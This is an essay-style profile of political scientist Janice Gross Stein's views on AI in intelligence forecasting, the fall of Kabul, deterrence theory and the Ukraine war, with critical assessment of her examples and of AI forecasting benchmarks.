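# Janice Gross Stein on artificial intelligence and international security

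## Who Janice Gross Stein is and where she speaks about AI

Janice Gross Stein (born 1943) is a Canadian political scientist at the University of Toronto. She studies how leaders and their advisers make decisions about war and peace, and why events so often surprise them. She was the founding director of the university's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy, and Canadian broadcasters regularly ask her to explain foreign crises. Since at least 2022 she has also spoken about whether artificial intelligence (AI) can help intelligence agencies foresee trouble, how it changes warfare, and what great-power competition over technology means for Canada. Nearly all of her comments on these subjects come from lectures, panels and a weekly podcast, so her views on AI are harder to establish than her views on the Cold War, about which she has written a book.

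### Career

Stein took her first degree and her doctorate at McGill University in Montreal and a master's degree at Yale, and she has taught at Toronto since 1982. Much of her early work was on the Middle East. Her department's page, University of Toronto's *Janice Stein*, lists a book on Israel's security choices in 1967 and another, *Psychology and Deterrence*, on why threats meant to restrain an opponent can fail. With Geoffrey Kemp she wrote about security in the Persian Gulf, and with Eugene Lang about Canada's war in Kandahar. (Afghanistan comes back in her main lecture on AI, where the fall of Kabul is the central example.)

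She is now the Belzberg Professor of Conflict Management. The Munk School's profile, *Janice Stein*, credits her with eight books and more than a hundred articles. It says her research combines cognitive science, psychology and international politics, and that her latest subject is "the intersection of geopolitics and technology". The University of Toronto's research directory entry, *Janice Stein*, highlights publications on other subjects, two on managing escalation in the Ukraine war and one on how a declining great power should behave.

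Stein has been director of the Munk School twice but no longer holds the job, although some online reference pages still list her as director. The University of Toronto dates her first term, as founding director, from 1998 to the end of 2014, and she still correctly uses that title. She became interim director on 1 July 2024, and the university extended her term to 31 August 2026, according to *Professor Mark Duggan appointed Director of the Munk School* (2025), a report in the student newspaper The Varsity. The Munk School announced that the economist Mark Duggan would take over the next day. The staff list in the school's *Leadership* now starts with his name and does not include hers.

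In 2022 Stein co-chaired the National Advisory Committee on the Indo-Pacific Strategy, which advised the Canadian government on its policy towards a region that includes China. She has lectured at the NATO Defense College in Rome, and after her first term at the Munk School she advised the university's president on international initiatives. Her closest formal tie to the technology business is probably with Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for science and technology start-ups, which lists her in *Janice Stein* as a fellow and strategic adviser on policy and governance.

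Stein's authority on AI comes from four decades of studying the people who would have to read a machine's forecast and act on it. None of this work is technical, so her remarks about those people deserve more weight than her remarks about what the machines can do.

### Cognitive bias

In almost everything she says about AI, Stein draws on the idea of cognitive bias from that research. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgment that comes from mental shortcuts or expectations. Suppose a hundred analysts guess how many months a shaky government will last. If their errors are random, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is close to the truth. But if they all start from the belief that governments with large armies do not collapse overnight, they err in the same direction, and averaging their guesses does not remove the error.

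In a lecture for the Canada School of Public Service's *Artificial Intelligence Is Here Series* (2022), Stein told Canadian officials that people rely on familiar patterns to save effort and cut through complexity, so "we often see the patterns that we expect to see." She described overconfidence as one of the main errors intelligence analysts make, and as a trap because they pass it on to the policymakers they advise.

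The moderator, Martin Green, then described a mistake of his own. Green ran intelligence assessment at the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States had made an unusual amount of secret intelligence public, and Green's own analysts were telling him to take it seriously. He still thought Vladimir Putin would never invade, which he later attributed to optimism bias.

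### *The Cult of Efficiency*

Stein's best-known book for general readers, *The Cult of Efficiency*, is about hospitals and schools. It began as the 2001 Massey Lectures, an annual series that Canada's public broadcaster airs and a Toronto press publishes. The book long predates the present interest in AI, but it is her fullest discussion of what happens when an institution uses a number to guide its decisions, a question that AI raises again.

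Stein opens *The Cult of Efficiency* with the case of her own mother, who was in hospital at 85 with a broken hip. According to Bronwyn Drainie's review in Quill and Quire, the unit's discharge co-ordinator stopped Stein in the hallway seven days after the operation, impatient for a departure date. The co-ordinator said Stein's mother had become "a negative statistic". Each further day in the bed lowered the unit's efficiency rating.

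Stein defines efficiency as "the best possible use of scarce resources" in pursuit of an end that people value. The co-ordinator could count the resource, which was days in a bed, but the rating left out the valued end, presumably an old woman who could walk again. The unit could have improved its score by sending her home too early. By Stein's definition, nobody can call a hospital efficient until somebody has said what the hospital is for. This is why she asks people who treat efficiency as good in itself what a thing is efficient at and for whom.

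Stein uses schooling as an example of how hard it is to establish what works. American schools have swung from more homework to less, and from phonics to whole-language reading and back, while standardized test scores have not materially improved. If teachers and parents cannot agree on what works, they can hardly say which school does it at the lowest cost.

A government that runs its own services has little reason to report on how well they do. Once it pays contractors to run them, it has to learn to evaluate and monitor, so the state that was supposed to shrink takes on new work. Stein made this point in a summary of the lectures, copied at the time on the personal website aaronland as *Janice Stein : The Cult of Efficiency* (2001). She wrote that citizens trust authority less than they did and want more choice, but "the escape from the state is more apparent than real." Somebody still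 has to set the standards and answer for them. The publisher, House of Anansi Press, describes the open question in *The Cult of Efficiency* as whether accountability will be "imposed or negotiated", and Stein's hope as new standards that citizens and governments negotiate together.

Stein uses an example from her own field. By her account, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy in the early 1960s that the United States had eighteen nuclear warheads for every Soviet one and should therefore launch an all-out attack, since it would lose three cities at most. Kennedy replied that even one city was too many. LeMay's calculations may have been correct, but Kennedy did not accept the goal they served.

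Drainie admired the book but complained that it was hard going, with too much abstraction and too few examples. Her passing remark that Stein's questions "are not really answerable" seems more damaging, though she does not intend it to be. A ward manager who must find a bed tonight gets little help from an unanswerable question, and she can at least learn something from a crude rating. The part of the book about accountability is the best reply available, since people who cannot find the right answer can still agree on a standard and revise it later. But that takes time and would not help the manager tonight. Readers who wanted a kinder view of efficiency could turn that same year to *The Efficient Society* by Joseph Heath, a philosopher at Stein's university. Quill and Quire's review presents Heath as defending Canada in the conservative vocabulary of markets and efficiency.

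Stein does not appear to have applied *The Cult of Efficiency* to AI, so the connection drawn here is an inference. Developers score a forecasting system by its error rate, the share of its predictions that prove wrong on cases it has not seen, and one can question that measure as Stein questioned the discharge rating. She came close to making this connection in the 2022 lecture, where she wanted officials to consider when to use AI for accuracy, when to use it for efficiency, and how to trade one against the other.

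Stein is more open to automation than readers of that book might expect. Her example was the Afghans who had helped Canada and needed visas to get out of Kabul after the Taliban took it. She leaned towards a fast system that made some mistakes over a slow one that left people stranded. This fits the book well enough, because she named the goal of getting people out alive before she talked about speed.

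### Where she speaks about AI, and what each source is worth

The 2022 lecture is the best available evidence of Stein's views on AI. The Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal officials, published a recording of about an hour and a half with a transcript, so readers can see her words in full and in context. She gives a prepared talk, then answers questions alongside Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In her answers she qualifies some points and changes the emphasis of others. The school published the recording in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stein was talking about software that finds patterns in large data sets, and her audience had not yet used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The lecture is therefore good evidence of how she reasons about prediction, but poor evidence of what she thinks about the AI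 of 2026.

The record of an earlier discussion with Lindsay is much thinner. On 22 April 2022 the two spoke on a panel that the Munk School held with the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the university's centre for research on technology and society. The panel was titled "Artificial Intelligence vs. Natural Stupidity", according to University of Toronto's *U of T event explores the 'myths of technology and the realities of war'*. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Munk School panel explores how information technologies affect the realities of war* is a fuller account, but it mostly summarizes Lindsay and quotes only two short phrases from Stein, one about Russian tanks and one about the advantage of democracies. The article ends by saying that AI will not replace human decision-makers soon. Stein may well agree, but the institute's writer wrote that sentence, and the argument behind it comes from an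 article by Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb, so it would be a mistake to quote it as Stein's view.

For the years since 2023 the university's records show her at several events on technology and AI, and they are nearly all announcements:

- On 17 January 2025 she took part in a symposium on technology and global affairs, open by invitation. In Munk School's *Faculty and Fellows Symposium* (2025) the organisers list her among "panelists and chairs" without saying which she was.
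- On 12 June 2025 she was the only speaker at an alumni evening at the National Arts Centre in Ottawa; the date and place come from a notice by Trinity College (2025), one of the university's colleges. The invitation, University of Toronto's *21st Century Geoeconomics*, promised a talk on how trade policy and AI are fusing economics and security into one "architecture" that will define Canada's next two decades.
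- On 30 March 2026 she was one of four speakers at an event about AI sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the AI it depends on. Munk School's *Canada and AI Sovereignty* (2026) names the others as Jaxson Khan and Sean Mullin, who were presenting a report on Canada's options, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who had called in a newspaper for a nationalized, public AI.

An event announcement is good evidence that Stein was due to speak on a subject, but of little else. The Ottawa invitation contains the closest thing to a thesis, and it reads like one she would defend, but it is publicity for an event. The 2026 event requires even more caution, because sharing a platform with Schneier does not show whether Stein supports or opposes nationalized AI.

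Canadians mostly encounter her through broadcasting. She sat for years on the foreign affairs panel of the Ontario public channel TVO, is a regular guest on its programme *The Agenda*, and has appeared many times on CBC television news. She also gives a weekly commentary on *The Bridge*, a podcast by the former CBC anchor Peter Mansbridge. The host picks the subject, which is usually a war. *Podcasts about munk school*, a podcast directory on ivy.fm, lists her on two programmes in one day in March 2026, both about the attack on Iran. Her remarks on such programmes show what she thought that week about the question she was asked, and she had no chance to revise them.

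Stein discusses the news with Rudyard Griffiths, chair of the Munk Debates, on *Friday Focus*, a half-hour weekly podcast that should be the richest source for her opinions on AI since ChatGPT. The Munk Debates is a charity that stages public debates in Toronto. It is separate from the Munk School, though both bear the same benefactor's name. According to the programme's page, Munk Debates' *Friday Focus*, donors of $50 a year get the full episodes 72 hours early, and the show returned from its summer break on 11 September 2026.

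The written descriptions of *Friday Focus* episodes are unreliable evidence of Stein's own views, though. One episode from 2023 deals entirely with AI, ahead of a Munk Debate on whether the technology threatens human existence, but its description lists the hosts' questions without their answers. The Munk Debates' notes for two episodes in spring 2026, one touching on Canada's AI strategy and the other on a papal letter about AI, do contain opinions, some of them sharp, but they don't reliably separate the two hosts' views. In the notes for the episode on the papal letter, the writer credits Griffiths by name with a claim about American power and Iran, but credits nobody for the remarks on AI. Without the audio, a sentence from those notes can be treated only as something said or endorsed on a programme Stein co-hosts, and Griffiths may have been the one who said it.

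## AI as an aid to intelligence and prediction

In a 2022 lecture for the Canada School of Public Service, Stein argued that AI can improve intelligence forecasts, and that officials hold AI to too strict a standard because they forget how badly people forecast.

### The argument

Stein defines an intelligence estimate as a prediction of what people, or a virus, will do. Cognitive biases cause systematic errors in human predictions, and people rarely know their own error rate, while developers can measure an AI's. She therefore argues that officials should compare an AI with the human judgment they would otherwise rely on, rather than ask whether it is perfect.

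She named six uses out of what she said were hundreds:

- finding patterns in intercepted voice communications
- mapping hidden networks from metadata, the records of who contacts whom
- tracing the money behind criminal and terrorist groups
- following migration by satellite
- predicting outbreaks of disease from web searches
- foreseeing breaks in supply chains from transport data

Several of these are ways of finding out what is already happening, so they count as prediction only in a broad sense. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) use "prediction" in this sense in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, to mean filling in any missing information.

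The claim about human error is well supported. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in a CIA journal, cites work by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who found that people are often overconfident, rely on small amounts of data without knowing it, and seldom revise their forecasts when they get new information.

Stein is right that we rarely know our own error rate, but agencies could change that. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and then loses. Nobody can tell from one battle whether he judged badly or was unlucky. The standard solution is to collect all the battles that generals gave a 70 percent chance of winning and check whether they won about seven in ten. An agency that recorded its forecasts as probabilities could score its analysts the same way.

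### Google Flu Trends

Stein told the officials that predicting outbreaks from Google searches was already known to work, and that the pandemic might have gone quite differently with such a system in place. She did not name a system. The best-known example, Google Flu Trends, has a mixed record.

Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008. From 50 million common search terms, engineers chose the 45 whose frequency best matched official American figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, early reports put the system's accuracy at 97 percent.

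The engineers compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by chance. They had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is popular in flu season. Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, called the result "part flu detector, part winter detector". The system missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came outside flu season. Google revised it, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Official figures that were three weeks old were a better guide to current flu levels.

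Official flu figures arrive late and incomplete. For a fairer comparison, Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, tested estimates from the service, which Google had closed in 2015, against the figures health officials had each week. Google's average squared error was still about 2.5 times as large, even without its worst season. But when they corrected Google's estimates with recent official data, the error fell by 44 percent, to below that of the incomplete official figures. Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in nearly every region.

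So web searches worked as a supplement to doctors' reports. Stein's suggestion about the pandemic has much less support, because the system failed in 2009 when a new virus appeared at an unusual time of year. The episode also weakens her point about known error rates. The 97 percent figure described past data and stopped being a guide once searches changed, probably in part because Google had changed its search engine.

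### The fall of Kabul

Stein's main example is the Taliban's capture of Kabul on 15 August 2021. By her account, one large American agency had predicted that President Ashraf Ghani's government would last at least two years after the US withdrawal, and another at least one. In early August the agencies then said the government might fall by the end of the year. President Biden believed there were months left and agreed to Ghani's request not to start an evacuation, which would have undermined confidence in the government. Canada got much of its intelligence from Washington and was surprised too. It left behind hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Afghans who had worked for it.

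The published record is messier. An October 2021 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Fox News, reviewed summaries of nearly two dozen classified assessments. OODA Loop's *Afghan Government Could Collapse Six Months After U.S. Withdrawal* (2021) covers a revision in June. *US military analysis says Kabul could fall to Taliban in 90 days* (Martinez and Finnegan, 2021) appeared three days before the city fell.

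| Date in 2021 | Forecaster | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | CIA | Government falls by the end of the year | Fox News |
| By mid-June | CIA | Report on prospects for a complete Taliban takeover "within two years" | Fox News |
| Mid-June | US intelligence agencies | Collapse possible six months after withdrawal | OODA Loop |
| 7 July | Defense Intelligence Agency | Government holds Kabul | Fox News |
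| 12 August | US military | Kabul isolated in 30 to 60 days, could fall in 90 | Martinez and Finnegan |

Stein is right that no agency foresaw the date of the Taliban takeover in August. But in May the CIA had put it at the end of the year. The closest match to her "at least two years" is the title about a takeover *within* two years, which means nearly the opposite. Political Wire's *Intelligence Warned of Afghan Military Collapse* (2021) quotes a New York Times report that the agencies had also warned a collapse could spread rapidly if the Taliban seized cities.

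Stein did not think a trained AI would have done better. In her view, predicting when something will happen is much harder than predicting whether it will, and there are few past cases to train on, many of them too different to be relevant. The agencies' record supports her first point. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Reports warned of Afghan defeat*, they had long expected the Taliban to win eventually but did not predict a collapse within weeks.

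Stein would have built an explicit model. Analysts write down what they think would bring the Taliban back to power, choose in advance the signs to watch for, and add new data every hour. She listed the Taliban forces' location, distance from Kabul, means of transport and rate of advance, as well as road conditions, where Afghan special forces were, and how thinly they were stretched.

An invented example shows why writing the assumptions down might help. Suppose the Taliban must take six cities to reach the capital, and analysts assume that each will hold for ten days, so the model predicts 60 days. Then two cities fall in two days. Analysts who keep the old assumption still expect the remaining four cities to hold for 40 days, but if they revise it to one day per city, they expect only four. If the assumption is written down, somebody is more likely to ask whether it is still right.

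Stein said that the first two northern provinces fell without any fighting on 5 August, and that she then told herself Kabul would fall imminently, but her dates need correcting. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, a detailed reconstruction from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, dates the fall of the first provincial capital, Zaranj, to 6 August. Zaranj is in the south-west, and its defenders fled to Iran. Sheberghan, in the north, fell on 7 August after a militia failed to hold off the Taliban. Kunduz fell by 8 August, after more than a month of fighting. Aybak fits her description best because it fell without a shot, but not until 9 August.

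Stein says Canada could have had aircraft in Kabul a week before the city fell, or by 8 August. If the alarm was the loss of northern capitals, officials had about a day to act on it. Her case is stronger if the alarm came earlier. The same reconstruction uses a public count of Afghan districts under Taliban control, which rose from 77 in mid-April to 104 in mid-June and 216 in mid-July. A model that tracked the rate of advance would have registered that last jump a month before Kabul fell.

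Her claim benefits from hindsight, though. The analyst who wrote the reconstruction had criticized the Afghan forces for years, but on 12 August he was still "legitimately shocked" at how fast the cities were falling, because he had believed the army would defend them. He had much of the data Stein lists, but his assumption about morale, which is not on her list, was wrong. A model could have contained the same assumption. To show that her indicators were as diagnostic as she says, someone would have to choose them in advance and test them on other besieged governments too, including some that survived.

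A false alarm could also have done harm, because an early evacuation might have helped cause the predicted fall of the government. Stein asked her audience which harm they would have advised ministers to minimize, and did not give her own answer.

### Visas, speed and error

Stein thought a trained AI could have sped up visas for the Afghans trying to leave Kabul, some of whom had applied years before. Canada had records of refugees from other wars whom it had accepted or rejected. Developers could have trained a system on those records, checked it for bias, measured its error rate and produced lists within 48 hours. Officials could have weighed that error rate against the two-year delays of human processing.

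Invented numbers can illustrate this trade-off. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 applicants qualify, and the system finds 90 percent of them but wrongly passes 10 percent of the rest. It misses 600 people and wrongly lists 400, an error rate of 10 percent. If officials loosen the system so that it finds 98 percent of those who qualify but wrongly passes 30 percent of the others, it misses only 120 people but wrongly lists 1,200. The error rate rises to 13.2 percent, yet 480 more people who qualify can get out. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to strand someone who qualifies than to admit someone who does not.

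These two errors harm different people. Those the system misses might be killed, and they can hardly appeal from a safe house in Kabul. A wrong listing mainly harms Canada, which might admit a security risk, and any qualified family that loses a seat on a full aircraft. Stein asked her audience what they would advise the minister, so she evidently expected a person to make the decision, but she did not say who would answer to the 600.

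The error rate would also be less informative than she suggests. A system trained on past decisions learns to reproduce them. If officials wrongly rejected a certain kind of applicant and the system does the same, the test counts the rejection as correct. Stein conceded that the predictions would almost inevitably reflect some of the earlier officials' biases. She replied that officials would at least know something about those biases beforehand, whereas nobody can calculate the errors of officials working unaided. That seems right, and it may be enough for people with two days to leave. But somebody would still have to check a sample of cases against the facts, such as whether the applicant had worked for Canadians.

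### Bias, bad data and air crashes

Stein warned in her lecture that data sets reflect the biases of the people who build them, and cited racial bias in software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Systematically leaving out certain kinds of data also introduces bias. Analysts who do not know these limits become overconfident. She told young officials that they did not need to be able to build such systems, but should always ask what data went into them. Her example was a bank's chief executive who refused to deal in derivatives because he did not understand them, and whose bank came through the financial crisis without very serious harm.

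Stein objects to discussing only the machine's bias. In the panel after the lecture, she compared the debate to a seesaw with all the bias on the AI's side, even though every analyst has unconscious biases that are harder to see and correct. Her complaint is fair, but a biased official affects only the files she handles, while a government that runs one system on every file repeats the same bias each time.

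Her example from aviation is weaker. She said that "97 point something" percent of crashes come from human error, without giving a source. Estimates in aviation safety writing are more often 70 to 80 percent. Even if her figure were right, it would not show that planes are safer without pilots, because it leaves out the crashes that pilots prevent. Suppose machines fail dangerously 100 times, pilots prevent a crash in 99 of those cases, and pilots cause 32 other crashes. Human error then accounts for 32 of the 33 crashes, or 97 percent, but removing the pilots would raise the number of crashes to 100.

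Jon Lindsay, the other panellist, replied by asking about the captain famous for saving his plane, evidently Chesley Sullenberger, who landed on the Hudson River in 2009. Stein then qualified her point, saying that automation does well in flying because the system is stable. She said there is no general rule, and one has to ask who is more likely to make which kind of error in a given environment.

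### Cheap prediction and human judgment

Lindsay had a theory about which environments suit AI. He and the economist Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, according to Georgia Tech. Judgment means deciding which outcomes matter and what to do about a prediction. In their National Interest article, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an AI may predict rain, but a person must decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

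In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of whatever people need to use with it, just as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. Prediction needs good data and clear judgment. A ride-hailing company has both, because it records millions of trips and everyone agrees that a faster route is better. In war the data are poor, the enemy may corrupt them, and people on the same side disagree about the goal. An army that relies more on AI therefore depends more on the people who supply the judgment.

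Lindsay made the same point to the officials with an everyday example. A neighbour of his was trying to get a camera to spot crushed beer cans on a production line, but glare, beads of water and slight rotations made this very hard. Lindsay said that anyone hoping to automate a national intelligence estimate should look at a problem like that first.

Stein agreed with nearly everything Lindsay said, and her cases fit his scheme. For example, a better forecast for Kabul would have given ministers more days, but they would still have had to choose between maintaining confidence in Ghani and getting people out. She put more emphasis on how bad unaided human prediction is, while Lindsay was more concerned with how rarely intelligence problems are stable enough for a machine to predict.

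### Point predictions

An audience member asked whether models could work in a world of erratic autocrats. Stein answered that research on decision-making can predict what two-thirds of people will do, but not whether the person of interest is among them. Intelligence work often requires a point prediction, a forecast of what one particular person or state will do, and no general model could predict precisely what Vladimir Putin would do.

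Her example was the article of about 7,000 words that Putin published in the summer of 2021, before he invaded Ukraine. She said the article would be 7,000 data points among 10 million if it were fed into a machine, and "would get lost". Human analysts, who know the history and culture, would give it due weight. She therefore thought analysts had a lot of job security, unlike radiologists, because AI was already very good at reading mammograms.

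Early evidence on forecasting supported her view. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, reports that in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50 percent to every question. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In early results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. The best models scored 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecast on some questions, and 0.136 when they could not.

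The gap has since nearly closed. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and corrects for the model's habitual biases. The system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several more systems were statistically level with them.

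Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the dispute, but its objections are specific. The human scores date from 2024 and come from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Many of the questions are unlike those governments ask. Some systems may also be copying betting markets, since one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

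A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2026 avoids the first of these problems, because professionals and bots answered the same 99 new questions and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. The professionals' team won, but so narrowly that chance could explain the result. The bots' score against the team was -1.25, up from -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

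Some of these questions were point predictions in Stein's sense. One in the same tournament asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026, which depends on what a single organization does. Nobody answers such a question precisely, but a probability can still be useful, and machines now give probabilities about as good as those of skilled people. Stein's doubts are more convincing when a leader decides in secret. These tests use public information and questions that resolve within months, so they provide little evidence of how well a machine would predict from an agency's secret files.

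Stein's argument about the essay no longer holds as she stated it. She pictured a system that learns from millions of data points at once, in which 7,000 would be less than a tenth of one percent. A current language model can read the whole essay, and forecasting systems like those on ForecastBench search for relevant documents before they answer. They could still mishandle it, because the top system on ForecastBench filters documents partly by age, and Putin's essay was seven months old by the time of the invasion. A system that kept the essay would then have to judge whether Putin meant it, which people also found hard, including Martin Green, the panel's moderator.

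Stein may yet be right about analysts' jobs, but her reason has weakened. If a machine can read the essay and forecast about as well as a good analyst, accuracy alone will not protect the analyst's job. A better reason, from Goldfarb and Lindsay, is that someone has to obtain information that a news search can't find, decide which questions are worth asking, and advise a minister on what a 30 percent chance of war justifies doing.

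## Deterrence, misperception and AI in war

Long before the fall of Kabul, Stein studied the intelligence failure of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel after Israeli analysts had judged Egypt too weak to attack. Her work on that war helped make her one of the main critics of deterrence theory, and it is her most directly relevant writing on what AI might do in a crisis.

### The standard theory and the objection to it

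Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening it with losses greater than the gains it expects. In the standard theory, a leader considering an attack multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and attacks only if the total exceeds the value of leaving things as they are.

Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 70 percent chance of losing 60. Its expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so a leader who is content with the status quo, and values it at 0, does not attack. The defender has to keep the expected value of attacking below 0, by making victory less likely or defeat more damaging, and make sure the leader knows this.

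In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), Stein and fellow political scientists Robert Jervis and Richard Ned Lebow objected that this leaves out leaders' emotions, perceptions and political troubles at home. A leader may act out of fear or need. If he expects to lose office unless something changes, he might value the status quo at −30, so an attack worth −12 is the better choice even though he knows the attack will probably fail. He may also misread the odds because he wants the attack to work. If he mistakes the 30 percent chance of success for 60 percent, the attack seems worth +36. The two problems often occur together, because a leader who feels he must act has a motive to believe he will succeed.

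These leaders are much harder to deter. To stop the leader who acts out of need but reads the odds correctly, the defender has to raise the threatened loss from 60 to about 86. If he also mistakes a 30 percent chance of success for 60 percent, the loss has to exceed 225. Threats that large may frighten him further and make the status quo look even worse to him. It might be easier to make the status quo more bearable. If he reads the odds correctly, he has no reason to attack once he values the status quo above −12. Stein has written about such measures as reassurance.

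### Egypt and Israel

Egypt had lost the Sinai peninsula to Israel in 1967. By 1973 its president, Anwar Sadat, faced a weak economy, an impatient public and stalled diplomacy. Stein starts her explanation of that year's war with these pressures, which made the status quo intolerable to Sadat.

Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This was reasonable for an all-out war, which Egypt could not have won. Sadat planned a smaller war, an approach scholars call designing around a deterrent. His army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles, and so force the great powers to take up the dispute again.

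In the invented numbers, a limited attack might have a 70 percent chance of gaining 40 and a 30 percent chance of losing 60, giving Egypt an expected value of +10. Israel could have been right that a large attack was worth −12 to Egypt and still have been surprised, because it had not assessed a limited one. Its analysts saw Egyptian forces gather at the canal but took the movements for an exercise because they had come to rely on Israel's deterrent. This is a good example of Stein's later point to Canadian officials that people see the patterns they expect to see.

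Lieberman (1995), in *Deterrence Theory*, reexamined Stein's evidence and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He covered both the 1973 war and the War of Attrition, the costly campaign that Egypt waged along the Suez Canal from March 1969 to August 1970. Stein considered the War of Attrition a clear failure of deterrence because Egypt attacked even though Israeli, Egyptian, American and Soviet intelligence all agreed that it was the weaker side.

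Lieberman objects that Stein examined isolated moments. He treats the years from 1948 to 1977 as one long rivalry in which each side learned what the other could and would do. In his account, Egypt attacked when weakness coincided with an opportunity and stopped once Israel had established a reputation for both capability and will. He rejects the view that political pressure led Egypt to misjudge the military balance. He concludes that a state may have to fight wars to prevent later ones.

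The +10 attack supports Lieberman to some extent, because a leader under no pressure would have launched it. His evidence from the quiet years after 1973 is less persuasive. Egypt was by then negotiating for the Sinai, and under the 1979 peace treaty it got the whole peninsula back. The peace may have held because of Israel's reputation, or because Egypt had less reason to fight.

### The dispute over cases

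Achen and Snidal (1989) attacked the case studies more broadly in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*. They granted that the critics' generalizations were impressive as history, but denied that these generalizations amounted to a theory or refuted the existing one.

Part of the problem is which cases get studied. Suppose 100 leaders are tempted to attack a neighbour. Threats dissuade 90 of them, leaving no event for historians to write about. The other ten start crises, and eight of those end in an attack. Someone who studies only the crises will find that deterrence fails 80% of the time, when it failed with only 8% of the 100 leaders.

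Achen and Snidal also thought the critics had misread the theory, which is about what leaders choose and does not require them to make mental calculations. It can explain much of what Stein and her colleagues found. The leader who values the status quo at −30 is rational, and the theory predicts that he will attack. The wishful leader is harder to explain, because his probability estimate is wrong for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

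I think the critics have a fair answer on the first kind of leader too, at least as far as policy goes.

A theorist can always explain an attack afterwards by assuming that the attacker placed less value on the status quo. But a defender needs to know that value before any attack, and it depends on the fears and domestic troubles that Stein wanted people to study.

The debate then turned to how often deterrence had worked. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had counted 31 successes among 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened to retaliate if another attacked a third. According to Lieberman, Lebow and Stein accepted only three after reviewing some ninety years of incidents.

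A gap that large comes from differences in definition. Suppose a state moves troops to a border, the neighbour's ally issues a warning, and no attack follows. One scholar records a success. Another drops the case unless there is evidence that the state meant to attack and that the warning changed its mind. The strict rule excludes bluffs and exercises, but it probably also excludes real successes, since leaders rarely leave a record of having backed down. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* describes a later data set, covering 1895 to 1985, that uses tighter criteria for threats and treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure.

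So neither 31 nor three gives a reliable success rate. Stein's work is better evidence that deterrence can fail in particular ways than that it usually fails. Her co-author Lebow goes further, calling deterrence "by its very nature a seriously flawed strategy". He divides the critique he developed with Stein into political, psychological and practical parts.

### Escalation in Ukraine

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine raised the related problem of how to help one side in a war without provoking a nuclear power. Stein examined this problem in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, a 2023 article in the Texas National Security Review. Escalation is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict, intended or not.

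Her subtitle borrows a phrase from the economist Thomas Schelling, the "threat that leaves something to chance". An adversary may not believe a leader who threatens nuclear war outright, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A threat to let a crisis continue until it might escalate out of control is more believable. Stein describes the American response as "learning by doing". Washington supplied heavier and longer-range weapons in stages, and each stage gave it some evidence of how Moscow would react to the next.

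This is a sensible way to act when nobody knows where the other side's limits are, but steps that pass without serious escalation are weaker evidence of those limits than they seem. If each of ten steps carried a 26 percent risk of serious escalation, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them caused it. The steps also differ, so Russian restraint over artillery is weak evidence of how Russia would respond to missiles that can reach its cities. And a government that has taken ten steps without serious escalation is likely to become overconfident about the eleventh, which is the error Stein warns intelligence analysts about.

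### Drones, open debate and public intelligence

Stein discussed the technology of that war on the April 2022 panel with Jon Lindsay, two months after the invasion. The Munk School's event description, *Artificial Intelligence vs. Natural Stupidity* (2022), contrasted the killer robots and cyberwar that people had expected with the propaganda, supply networks and "grim war of attrition" that they saw instead.

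According to the University of Toronto report of the discussion, Stein said small, cheap Turkish drones had been decisive against the "clunky, old-fashioned approach" of Russian tanks. She presumably meant the Bayraktar TB2, which has a twelve-metre wingspan and costs several million dollars, which is cheap only for a military aircraft. Russian air defences had largely pushed it back from the front by that summer. Her general point has held up better than her example, because both armies went on to use huge numbers of much smaller drones, many costing a few hundred dollars.

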